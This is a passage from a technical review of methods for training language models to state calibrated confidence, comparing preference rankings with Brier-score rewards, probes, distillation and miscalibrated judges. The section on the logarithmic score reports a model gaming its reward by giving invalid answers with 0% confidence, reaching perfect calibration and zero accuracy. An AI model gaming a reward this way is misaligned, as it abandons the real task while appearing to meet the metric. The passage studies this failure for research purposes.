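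LoVeC comes closest to the missing experiment. GPT-4o, a stronger model than the students, gave numerical ratings to sentences they had written, but DPO used only the resulting order. A judge that ranked the two versions by how close their confidence scores were to its own ratings would have put the same one first in every pair of single-sentence responses. LoVeC's results should therefore apply to such a judge if it can check facts as well as GPT-4o did with search results.

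These experiments don't show that ranking alone is enough to train calibrated confidence. LoVeC writes the target score into every preferred response, but a student's own samples may never contain that score. LoVeC and CURE also train their students to imitate responses with corrected confidence before using DPO, so both students have already learned from numerical targets.

LACIE avoids these two shortcuts because its pairs consist entirely of sampled responses and it has no imitation stage. It is the best evidence that preference pairs alone can make confidence more informative, but it used known answers to order the responses. None of the experiments tests whether a stronger model would produce an equally useful order if it were simply given several answers and told to rank them.

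The test would need few new components. LoVeC's student could generate several scored versions of each paragraph for GPT-4o to rank. One student could then train on those rankings, and another on GPT-4o's numerical ratings of the same paragraphs. Comparing the two would show how much calibration is lost by training on rankings alone.

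## Training on a numerical target instead of an ordering

Training on Brier scores directly keeps the size of each error, which is lost when answers are only ranked by those scores. The judge only has to mark each answer right or wrong. Nobody has to know the success rate in advance, because it comes from averaging many marks.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build the Brier score into reinforcement learning. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the student reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

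R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tungsten example, "tungsten, 90%" earns 0.99, "tungsten, 60%" earns 0.84, "tantalum, 40%" earns −0.16 and "tantalum, 90%" earns −0.81. A sensible judge would choose the same order, but the reward also records the distances. Raising the confidence from 60% to 90% gains 0.15 for the right answer, while raising it from 40% to 90% loses 0.65 for the wrong one.

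The student writes 32 responses to each question. GRPO then compares their rewards, and the push on each response grows with its distance from the group's average. For an answer with success rate q, the expected reward is

q² − (c − q)².

The second term is zero only when c equals q, so the student does best by stating its true success rate. The first term grows with q, so the student should also choose the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, because that gets a reward of zero.

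That protection depends on the Brier score being bounded. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score in the reward, a student that correctly stated a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, so it would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and state 0%. The same holds for any success rate below about 65%. A larger bonus for correct answers lowers this threshold, but no finite bonus removes it.

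Damani and colleagues tested the problem on a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from five options and predicts the next draw. With the logarithmic score, the model soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which resulted in a perfect ECE and zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it reached 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse, although it was slightly less accurate. Rewarding only calibration, without the correctness term, reduced accuracy on real questions to zero as well.

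In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

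| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still high. The result was less clear after training on mathematics, where RLCR matched the classifier's ECE of 0.10 but had a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78).

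### The same reward from risk thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the RLCR reward from the choice between answering and declining. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining to answer earns 2t − 1. A student with success rate q expects 2q − 1 from answering, so answering is better only when q is above t.

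Now let the student state a confidence c, and let a simple rule answer whenever t is at or below c and decline otherwise. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average reward is

- for a correct answer: c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²
- for a wrong answer: −c + (c − c²) = −c²

Both lines equal z − (c − z)². The lottery comparisons described earlier use the same idea but draw one threshold at a time, whereas here the average over all thresholds is exact. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a version of the logarithmic score with a capped penalty.

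Wu and colleagues also tried random thresholds, telling the student the value of t in the prompt and penalising wrong answers by t/(1 − t). The student's refusal rate barely changed with t and was too high even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add. The size of the penalty may also have contributed, since it reaches 99 at t = 0.99, whereas the averaged reward never falls below −1. Under either explanation, training with lotteries could run into the same problem.

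They used the averaged reward to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, then tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Its error on a smoothed version of ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the same model trained only for correctness. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79, and its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1%.

The model then answered SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without further training. Its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 for the original model, so the improvement in telling better answers from worse ones transferred. But its stated percentages remained far too high, with only 6% of answers right and a calibration error of 0.46. These results only partly support Wu and colleagues' description of calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects.

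### Whether calibration rewards reduce accuracy

RLCR reduced accuracy by almost nothing in Damani and colleagues' experiments, 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that any reward combining accuracy and calibration has a built-in tradeoff. In an overconfident model, high-confidence responses are usually right more often than low-confidence ones. Training for accuracy makes those responses more common, which raises average confidence, while training for calibration has to lower it, so the two goals push the model's parameters in opposite directions.

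This doesn't contradict the RLCR proof, which shows which behaviour has the highest expected reward but not how easily training reaches it. The conflict may also be weaker than the derivation suggests, because Ma and colleagues hold the success rate fixed when they calculate the calibration gradient. In an overconfident model, a rise in accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

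DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation) gives the reasoning and answer tokens the usual reward for correctness, and penalises the confidence tokens by the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the answer's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct answers in its group of eight. If six of the eight are right and the two components have equal weight, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one.

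A student that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should state 75% here, but the absolute difference, which favoured complete certainty in the first section, favours 87.5%. DCPO still gets good results, as the averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 8B show.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
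| GRPO, correctness only | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's accuracy is 3.9 points lower than the first GRPO row's, but only 0.9 points lower than the second's. The second row is the fairer comparison because the RLCR student has to state its confidence. RLCR was more accurate than the second row on three of the five benchmarks. It was less accurate on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, by 7 and 4 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so a few answers make a large difference.

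The results for programming favour Ma and colleagues more clearly. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 51.4% with GRPO, 48.2% with RLCR and 51.5% with DCPO. But Wu and colleagues used the same reward formula as RLCR with a different training algorithm, and accuracy rose on all three of their mathematics tests, so the formula does not always reduce accuracy.

Separating the rewards seems to protect accuracy, but doing so in two stages may weaken calibration. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its uncertainty analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. DCPO trains both parts at the same time, which may explain its better results. A later section compares RLCR with another method, CaOPD.

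### Confidence levels the student never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence level only after the student has stated it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. The models mostly stated a few high values, even when their answers were wrong.

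They show that the expected gradient on a confidence level's logit equals the probability of stating that level, multiplied by how far its expected reward exceeds the average. The logit of a level with a probability of one in 1,000 therefore hardly changes, even if stating it would earn a high reward. Such a level would appear in only about 3% of groups of 32 responses.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model had changed how often it gave each of the few confidence values it used most, which corrected its average confidence without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

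Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The student answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome. If 35 of the 50 responses are correct, the target is 85% for the correct ones and 35% for the others. The student learns to write these targets after all its responses, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

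Without adjustment, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%, because many questions are always right or always wrong. CalibSFT therefore draws an equal number of responses for each target value. Before this balancing, the average target for each question equals its success rate. Afterwards it may not, so the method relies on reinforcement learning to finish calibrating the model. Wang and colleagues report that, in tests on 16 benchmarks, CalibSFT lowered calibration error and improved discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, while accuracy stayed about the same.

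### A Brier loss over all confidence levels

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling confidence levels at all. The student answers each question once, and training uses the probability of every number it could write next. If s(k) is the probability of writing k as a percentage, the loss is

L = Σ s(k) × (k/100 − z)².

If the student drew its confidence from s, this would be its average Brier score. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the confidence level closest to its success rate.

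To see how this differs from a ranking, suppose the student writes "90%" with probability 0.80, "70%" with 0.15 and "50%" with 0.05. The gradient pushes the logits of the three levels as follows:

| Level | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | Average when q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.0192 | −0.0608 | −0.0048 |
| 70% | −0.0084 | +0.0366 | +0.0051 |
| 50% | −0.0108 | +0.0242 | −0.0003 |

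Right answers are more common, but each wrong answer lowers the probability of "90%" about three times as much as a right answer raises it. On average, training shifts probability from "90%" to "70%", the calibrated figure. The updates are still proportional to s(k), so the probabilities of very rare levels still change slowly. However, each answer updates every level, even those that weren't sampled.

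Li and colleagues trained three student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o, a stronger model, marked the HotpotQA answers right or wrong instead of ranking them. The table averages results over HotpotQA and four datasets that the students had not trained on.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
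|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 57.5% | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 56.1% | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.9% | 53.3% | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

ConfTuner also reports results for the Llama student retrained with LACIE, the preference method that uses a listener, which had an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.62. LACIE doesn't try to make percentages match accuracy, so AUROC is the fairer measure, and ConfTuner scores higher on that too. ConfTuner training also helped when Llama was asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage, giving an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the original model.

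### Giving the student a percentage to copy

A developer can also write a suitable percentage into each response and train the student to imitate it. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Xi, Zhang and colleagues get the percentage from a linear probe on the student's hidden states (its internal activations) just before it writes the answer. They fitted the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the student's answer was correct. On new TriviaQA questions, the probe's ECE for Qwen3 14B was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

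The model then wrote 20 responses to each training question. Xi and colleagues replaced every stated confidence with the probe's score, kept responses whose wording matched the new number, and fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of them. The fine-tuned model states its confidence without the probe.

They compared this with two other labels: the share of the 20 responses that are correct, and the share that agree with the given answer, which requires no answer key. They also trained ConfTuner on the same task. The new tasks are three other sets of factual questions.

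| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Share correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share in agreement | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe, score for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe, average for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

The fine-tuned students were about two points more accurate than the original model. This gain came from starting with the base version, since it also appeared when the confidence labels were unchanged. With those labels, ECE on new tasks stayed at 0.522.

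Surprisingly, the probe beats the share of correct responses, even though that share better estimates the model's accuracy on each training question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn the probe's scores because they come from its own hidden states. The measured share also reflects differences that the student cannot detect and can only memorise. This fits the earlier example of 100 obscure questions that all look the same to the student.

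The probe has trouble detecting mistakes that the student makes consistently. When the student gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, the probe's score still averaged 0.67. Measuring confidence by agreement among samples has the same weakness, because repeated mistakes count as agreement. The probe's scores were also no longer calibrated on mathematics problems, though they still ranked the answers usefully.

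ConfTuner had the best discrimination on new tasks, but the student sometimes gave conflicting confidences within a response. Among responses that stated a confidence both during the reasoning and at the end, the two figures differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases with ConfTuner, compared with 0.1% with the probe method, which rewrites both numbers.

### Costs compared with preference pairs

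The methods differ more in how many responses they need than in how they obtain labels.

| Method | Labels | Student responses | Generates during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACIE's preference pairs | Right-or-wrong marks and a listener | 10 per question, 100,000 in total | No |
| ConfTuner | Right-or-wrong marks | 1 per question, 2,000 in total | No |
| Self-distillation from a probe | Marks to fit the probe, and hidden states | 20 per question | No |
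| Self-distillation from agreement | None | 20 per question | No |
| CalibSFT | Right-or-wrong marks | 50 per question | Only in the later reinforcement learning |
| DCPO | Right-or-wrong marks | 8 per question in each pass | Yes |
| RLCR | Right-or-wrong marks | 32 per question, 640,000 in total | Yes |

Preference pairs don't reduce the need for labels in practice, since LACIE, LoVeC and CURE all needed known answers or fact-checks. Once a developer has such labels, ConfTuner can use them directly, with one fiftieth as many responses as LACIE. Li and colleagues measured four minutes of training for ConfTuner on four graphics processors, compared with 26 minutes for LACIE.

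Reinforcement learning takes the most compute because the student has to keep writing new responses. Training DCPO without this on-policy generation lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 56.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.223. While a student is still improving at the task, its success rate changes, so marks on its old answers go out of date. If the answers are already good enough and only the confidence needs work, the results for ConfTuner and the probe suggest that a fixed set of responses is enough.

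### When to use a ranking

A ranking makes sense when the judge can compare answers but can't determine whether each one is correct. Suppose the student proposes four designs for an experiment that nobody has run. The judge may identify one design as better controlled than another without being able to predict whether either would succeed. DPO can use that comparison, but RLCR and ConfTuner can't because they need an outcome for each answer.

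In that situation, the student can learn from rankings to propose better designs, and perhaps to sound less sure of weaker ones, but rankings don't provide target values for its percentages. A small set of similar tasks with known outcomes could be used to calibrate them, through isotonic regression or a loss like ConfTuner's. ConfTuner's success with 2,000 marked answers suggests that the set need not be huge, provided it resembles the tasks the student will face.

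A developer could also use both signals in one response, training the answer tokens on the ranking and the confidence tokens on the marks. DCPO's separate rewards show that this split can work when both signals come from marks, but none of these experiments tests it with a ranking.

Preference training can also be reasonable for a developer who already has a DPO pipeline and good numerical ratings to build pairs from, since LoVeC's DPO student was better calibrated than its GRPO student on PopQA, though not on the training dataset. But if the judge can mark answers reliably and the goal is an accurate percentage, converting its marks to a ranking only discards information the student needs.

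## When the judge is miscalibrated or knows more than the student

Most of the calculations so far assumed a judge that always identifies the correct answers. A real judge can distort the student's confidence in three ways. It can mark wrong answers as right, which makes the student look more reliable than it is. It can be overconfident in its comparisons and treat a near-tie as a clear win. Even if it never misjudges an answer, it can also pass its own certainty on to the student, which then states 99% confidence on questions it gets right only 60% of the time.

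### Marking wrong answers as right

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the student's correct answers but also 30% of its wrong ones. These rates are illustrative. Let h be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and q the student's success rate. The student's apparent success rate is then

r = hq + f(1 − q).

For q = 0.5, this gives 0.475 + 0.15 = 0.625, so a numerical loss such as ConfTuner's would train the student to state about 62.5% confidence in answers that are right half the time. A success rate of 0.9 appears as 0.885, which is slightly too low, but a success rate of 0.1 appears as 0.365. This judge would therefore make the student most overconfident on hard questions, where models already tend to be overconfident.

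Rankings based on single outcomes are more sensitive to this error because of the 50% threshold. The higher of two stated percentages now wins a share r of the comparisons instead of a share q, so training favours it whenever r is above one half. That happens when

q > (0.5 − f) / (h − f) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31.

Suppose a group of answers has a success rate of 0.4, β is 0.1, and the student starts out equally likely to write either percentage. With an accurate judge, DPO would teach the student to prefer the lower percentage by 58 to 1. With the lenient judge, r is 0.56, and the student would learn to prefer the higher percentage by 11 to 1, even though most of the answers are wrong.

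The table shows how the threshold moves for other judges.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Apparent success rate at q = 0.5 | Success rate above which high confidence wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 30% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.73 | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 5% | 0.38 | 0.69 |

A judge that accepts half of all wrong answers pushes the student to maximum confidence on everything. A very strict judge makes the student too cautious. If the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, the threshold stays at 0.5, however many errors there are. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, the judge in the second row is wrong only 17.5% of the time, compared with 30% for the judge in the fourth row, but it moves the threshold further from 0.5. The fourth judge would still distort the confidence of a student trained with a numerical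 loss, which would learn to say 66% where the true rate is 90%, and 34% where the true rate is 10%.

A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor predictor of how a judge will change the student's stated confidence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates separately, using human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. For pairs that include an answer from Alpaca-13B, it calculates how often the judge agrees with people who preferred Alpaca's answer and how often with people who preferred the other. A developer could do the same with student answers labeled correct or wrong, and a later section explains how to use those labels to correct the judge.

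The earlier methods for recovering the missing scale don't solve this problem, because they take the judge's marks as the truth. Weighting pairs by their Brier difference, or ranking percentages by a success rate measured over many answers, would lead the student to the level nearest 62.5%.

### Errors that the judge shares with the student

The judge's errors do more harm when they fall on the same questions as the student's. Suppose the student gives 100 answers on popular history, 40 of them right, and 100 on chemistry, 60 of them right. The judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones. If its errors are random, 18 of those 30 will be about history and 12 about chemistry. But if the judge has learned the same historical myths as the student, all 30 could be about history.

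| Topic | Correct | Accepted, random errors | Accepted, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular history | 40% | 56% | 68% |
| Chemistry | 60% | 69% | 57% |

Random errors inflate both figures but keep them in the right order, so a student trained with a numerical loss would still learn to be more confident about chemistry. Shared errors reverse the order, so the student would learn to be more confident on the topic where it is less reliable, and discrimination would suffer as well as calibration. The judge accepts 125 answers and makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so they can't be told apart by its overall accuracy.

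Shared errors can also change the answers themselves. If the judge always accepts a popular myth but accepts only 95% of correct answers, the myth is the safer answer for the student. When errors are random, no particular wrong answer is accepted more often than the others, so training doesn't steer the student toward any of them. Models trained on much of the same text may well share misconceptions, which is a reason to check the judge on the student's own confident mistakes as well as on a general test.

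More data does not remove this kind of bias. In the first example, the measured success rate would typically fall within about 7 points of 62.5% with 50 marks, and within about 0.7 points with 5,000. It converges on 62.5% rather than the true 50%. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) likewise warn in *SCOPE* that even a small systematic error rate in pairwise verdicts can distort the training signal.

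Asking the judge about the same answer several times helps only if its verdict varies between attempts. If it has an independent 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer each time, a majority vote over five attempts cuts that chance to 16%. If it always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers, the error rate stays at 30% however many votes are taken. Swapping the order of two answers can offset position bias, but no similar swap can offset a false belief.

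### Judges that are too sure of their comparisons

An ordinary DPO pair records only which answer won, so training treats a judgment the same whether the judge was 51% or 99% sure. The judge's certainty matters when a developer uses it to drop near-ties, weight pairs as LiPO-λ does, or set a target for the student as Gu and colleagues do.

In the earlier example of that last method, the student's target was 46% for the order A, B, C and 38% for B, A, C, because A and B were almost tied. If an overconfident judge tripled the rewards behind these figures, the targets would become 64% and 35%, and the student would learn a clear preference between two answers of nearly equal quality.

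Several studies have compared judges' confidence with how often they are right. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5, as the judge, for the probability that one answer was better than the other. Badshah and colleagues tested smaller open models on three sets of answer pairs with human preferences. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. The table compares stated confidence with the token probability of the verdict. The last two columns give ECE, except for GPT-5, where they give a similar average error over confidence bins.

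| Judge | Test | Accuracy | Error, stated confidence | Error, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Chatbot Arena prompts | 81% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MT-Bench | 73% | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RewardBench | 76% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chatbot Arena | 75% | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | JudgeBench | 50% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | JudgeBench | 27% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Nemo | JudgeBench | 20% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

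For every judge except Mistral Nemo, stated confidence was closer to accuracy than token probability was. Most of the calibration errors were large. GPT-4o's confidence on JudgeBench clustered between 90% and 100%, although it chose correctly only half the time. Some models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties or unusable replies counted as wrong, so their figures may exaggerate how badly they judge.

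Stated confidence can have a lower ECE than token probability and still be worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On the three tests, Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.50, so discarding its least confident verdicts would remove right and wrong ones at about the same rate. Its token probability had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.73. A developer who wants to discard doubtful comparisons should therefore use this judge's token probabilities, even though they match its accuracy less closely.

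Badshah and colleagues used the usual remedy for position bias, asking the judge in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. If a confident verdict flips when the answers swap places, the average moves towards 50%, correctly indicating doubt. In their tests, the averaged probability usually had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the judge's stated confidence or the token probability from a single order.

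A judge can also be calibrated on average but unreliable on particular kinds of comparison. Suppose it states 80% confidence on a large set of verdicts, half about chemistry and half about law, and is right 95% of the time on chemistry and 65% on law. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore measures bias separately within each group of comparisons and each band of confidence, and uses the largest error as the group's score. This check is more useful for training a student, because a systematic error on one topic can teach the student the wrong confidence for that topic.

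### Accuracy on close comparisons

The student's sampled answers to one question often resemble each other, so the judge's accuracy on close pairs matters more than its average accuracy. In a study by Tian, Han and colleagues, the most accurate judges on JudgeBench were Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1, both at 77% with an ECE of 0.12. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 64% (ECE 0.18) and GPT-4.1 reached 63% (ECE 0.26). More accurate judges were generally better calibrated. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better on the same pairs.

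Landesberg shows that a judge can look adequate overall and still rank badly. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but after subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation was only 0.27. Much of the agreement came from recognising that some prompts tended to get worse answers than others. That doesn't help a ranking loss, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

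GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt received equal scores 67% of the time. When it had to pick the best of the four answers, with ties broken at random, it succeeded for 32% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

Direct comparison cut the tie rate from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs, and GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 81% of the pairs it decided. Agreement was 94% where the reference scores were far apart but only 66% where they were close. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, so the 81% is higher than it would be for a student's ordinary samples.

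Pairs that differ only in stated confidence are also hard to judge. To choose between "tungsten, 90%" and "tungsten, 60%", the judge has to know whether tungsten is correct, and it has no alternative answer to compare. Good results on pairs with different answers may therefore overstate how well a judge can rank percentages. None of these studies measures accuracy on pairs that differ only in confidence.

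### A teacher that has seen the answer

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest study of the third problem, in which the student picks up certainty from a stronger source. It covers self-distillation, not rankings. The student writes a response, and a teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. At deployment, the student has only the question.

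Let q(x) be the student's success rate on question x, and let q_T(x, z) be the teacher's success rate when it also has the information z. The student might solve a chemistry problem 60% of the time, while the teacher, given the solution, would succeed 98% of the time. A stated confidence of 98% would then be calibrated for the teacher but far too high for the student.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues prove three results about this situation:

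- If the extra information reveals anything about whether the answer will be correct, no rule that uses only the question can reproduce the teacher's confidence. The rule with the smallest squared error is to state q(x), the student's own success rate.
- If the extra information reveals anything about how to solve the problem, the teacher's responses vary less than the student's. Matching them makes the student's token probabilities sharper than its own knowledge justifies.
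- If developers choose information that helps the teacher, its average success rate is higher than the student's, so its confidence is too high a target.

The bias in the third result appears because developers give the teacher correct solutions rather than a representative mix of favorable and unfavorable information. Suppose instead that the extra information revealed a fatal mistake in 40% of cases and confirmed the answer in the other 60%. A calibrated teacher's confidence would be 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, so it would still average 60%, which is the student's success rate.

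In LoVeC, by contrast, GPT-4o rated the student's sentences by checking them against search results that the student couldn't see. Those results lowered some ratings and raised others, so they didn't make the ratings systematically too high for the student. After training on these ratings with DPO, the student was well calibrated on new subjects from the same dataset.

The experiments tested two students, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B, on multiple-choice chemistry and on choosing the right software tool and inputs for a user's request. In the version of self-distillation shown below, the teacher saw a reference solution. The researchers propose CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation) as a fix. The table gives the overconfidence gap in percentage points.

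| Student and task | Gap before | Gap, distilled | Gap, CaOPD | ECE before | ECE, distilled | ECE, CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, chemistry | +58.7 | +48.1 | −11.8 | 0.587 | 0.486 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3 8B, tools | +32.4 | +32.0 | −0.7 | 0.324 | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | +49.3 | +43.0 | +8.1 | 0.492 | 0.429 | 0.176 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | +36.7 | +30.5 | +17.0 | 0.367 | 0.304 | 0.177 |

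Ordinary self-distillation raised average confidence in every row, as the argument predicts. For Qwen on chemistry, confidence rose from 90% to 97%, but accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap narrowed. Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe distillation as making overconfidence worse, but these figures don't support that. It would be fairer to say that distillation made both students more capable but left them severely overconfident.

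Discrimination here means how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. It collapsed only for Qwen on the tools task, falling from 0.40 to 0.09 because the student stated almost complete certainty every time. Elsewhere the changes were smaller and went in both directions.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's knowledge. In the prompts that Zhang, Peng and colleagues reproduce, the solution shown to the teacher ends with a stated confidence of 1.0. The teacher could have copied that number instead of working out from the solution that the answer was certain. Removing the stated confidence from the solution would separate these two explanations.

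### Replacing the teacher's confidence

CaOPD keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces its confidence with the student's measured success rate. The student answers each question eight times, and a checker marks the answers. If six are correct, the researchers replace the confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt with 0.75. Training then proceeds as before, so the student still learns the reasoning from a teacher that has seen the solution, but it learns its confidence from its own results. The researchers repeat the measurement during training because the success rate changes as the student improves.

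The repair lowered ECE and raised discrimination in all four cases, while accuracy changed little or rose slightly. However, Qwen became underconfident on chemistry, stating 38% confidence on average when it was right 50% of the time. On the tools task, its average confidence was close to its accuracy, but its ECE was still 0.228 because overconfidence on some answers offset underconfidence on others.

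The number of answers per question affected calibration but not accuracy. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tried between one and 32 answers and found that the student was overconfident with fewer than eight.

Calibration carried over from tools to chemistry, but not the other way. After CaOPD training on tools, Qwen had an ECE of 0.358 on chemistry, compared with 0.599 after ordinary self-distillation, although its discrimination was no better. After CaOPD training on chemistry, its ECE on tools was 0.307, compared with 0.329 after ordinary self-distillation and 0.324 before any training. Its stated confidence on tools still averaged 95%, while it was right 65% of the time.

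The researchers also tested a version that measures how many of the student's answers agree with an answer from the teacher, instead of marking them directly. For Qwen, ECE was 0.271 on chemistry and 0.240 on tools, almost as low as with the checker. But the teacher's reference solutions came from the dataset, so its answers were probably nearly always right. If a stronger model had to answer without them, any mistake it shared with the student would count as a success.

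### The comparison with RLCR

RLCR also trains confidence on the student's own results, by adding a Brier penalty to the reward. Zhang, Peng and colleagues compared RLCR with a version of CaOPD in which the teacher sees one of the student's successful answers instead of a reference solution. GRPO, which here rewards only correctness, shows how accurate the student becomes when trained by reinforcement learning without a calibration penalty.

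| Student and task | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, CaOPD | ECE, GRPO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, chemistry | 74.5% | 65.8% | 80.3% | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3 8B, tools | 65.7% | 61.9% | 70.9% | 0.304 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 59.7% | 53.4% | 64.0% | 0.353 | 0.229 | 0.241 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | 68.4% | 60.6% | 67.6% | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.180 |

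CaOPD was more accurate than RLCR by 7 to 14.5 points. It was clearly better calibrated on the tools task, but on chemistry the two methods had nearly the same ECE, and RLCR did slightly better with Olmo. CaOPD had a lower Brier score and better discrimination in every row, though its higher accuracy probably explains part of the Brier difference.

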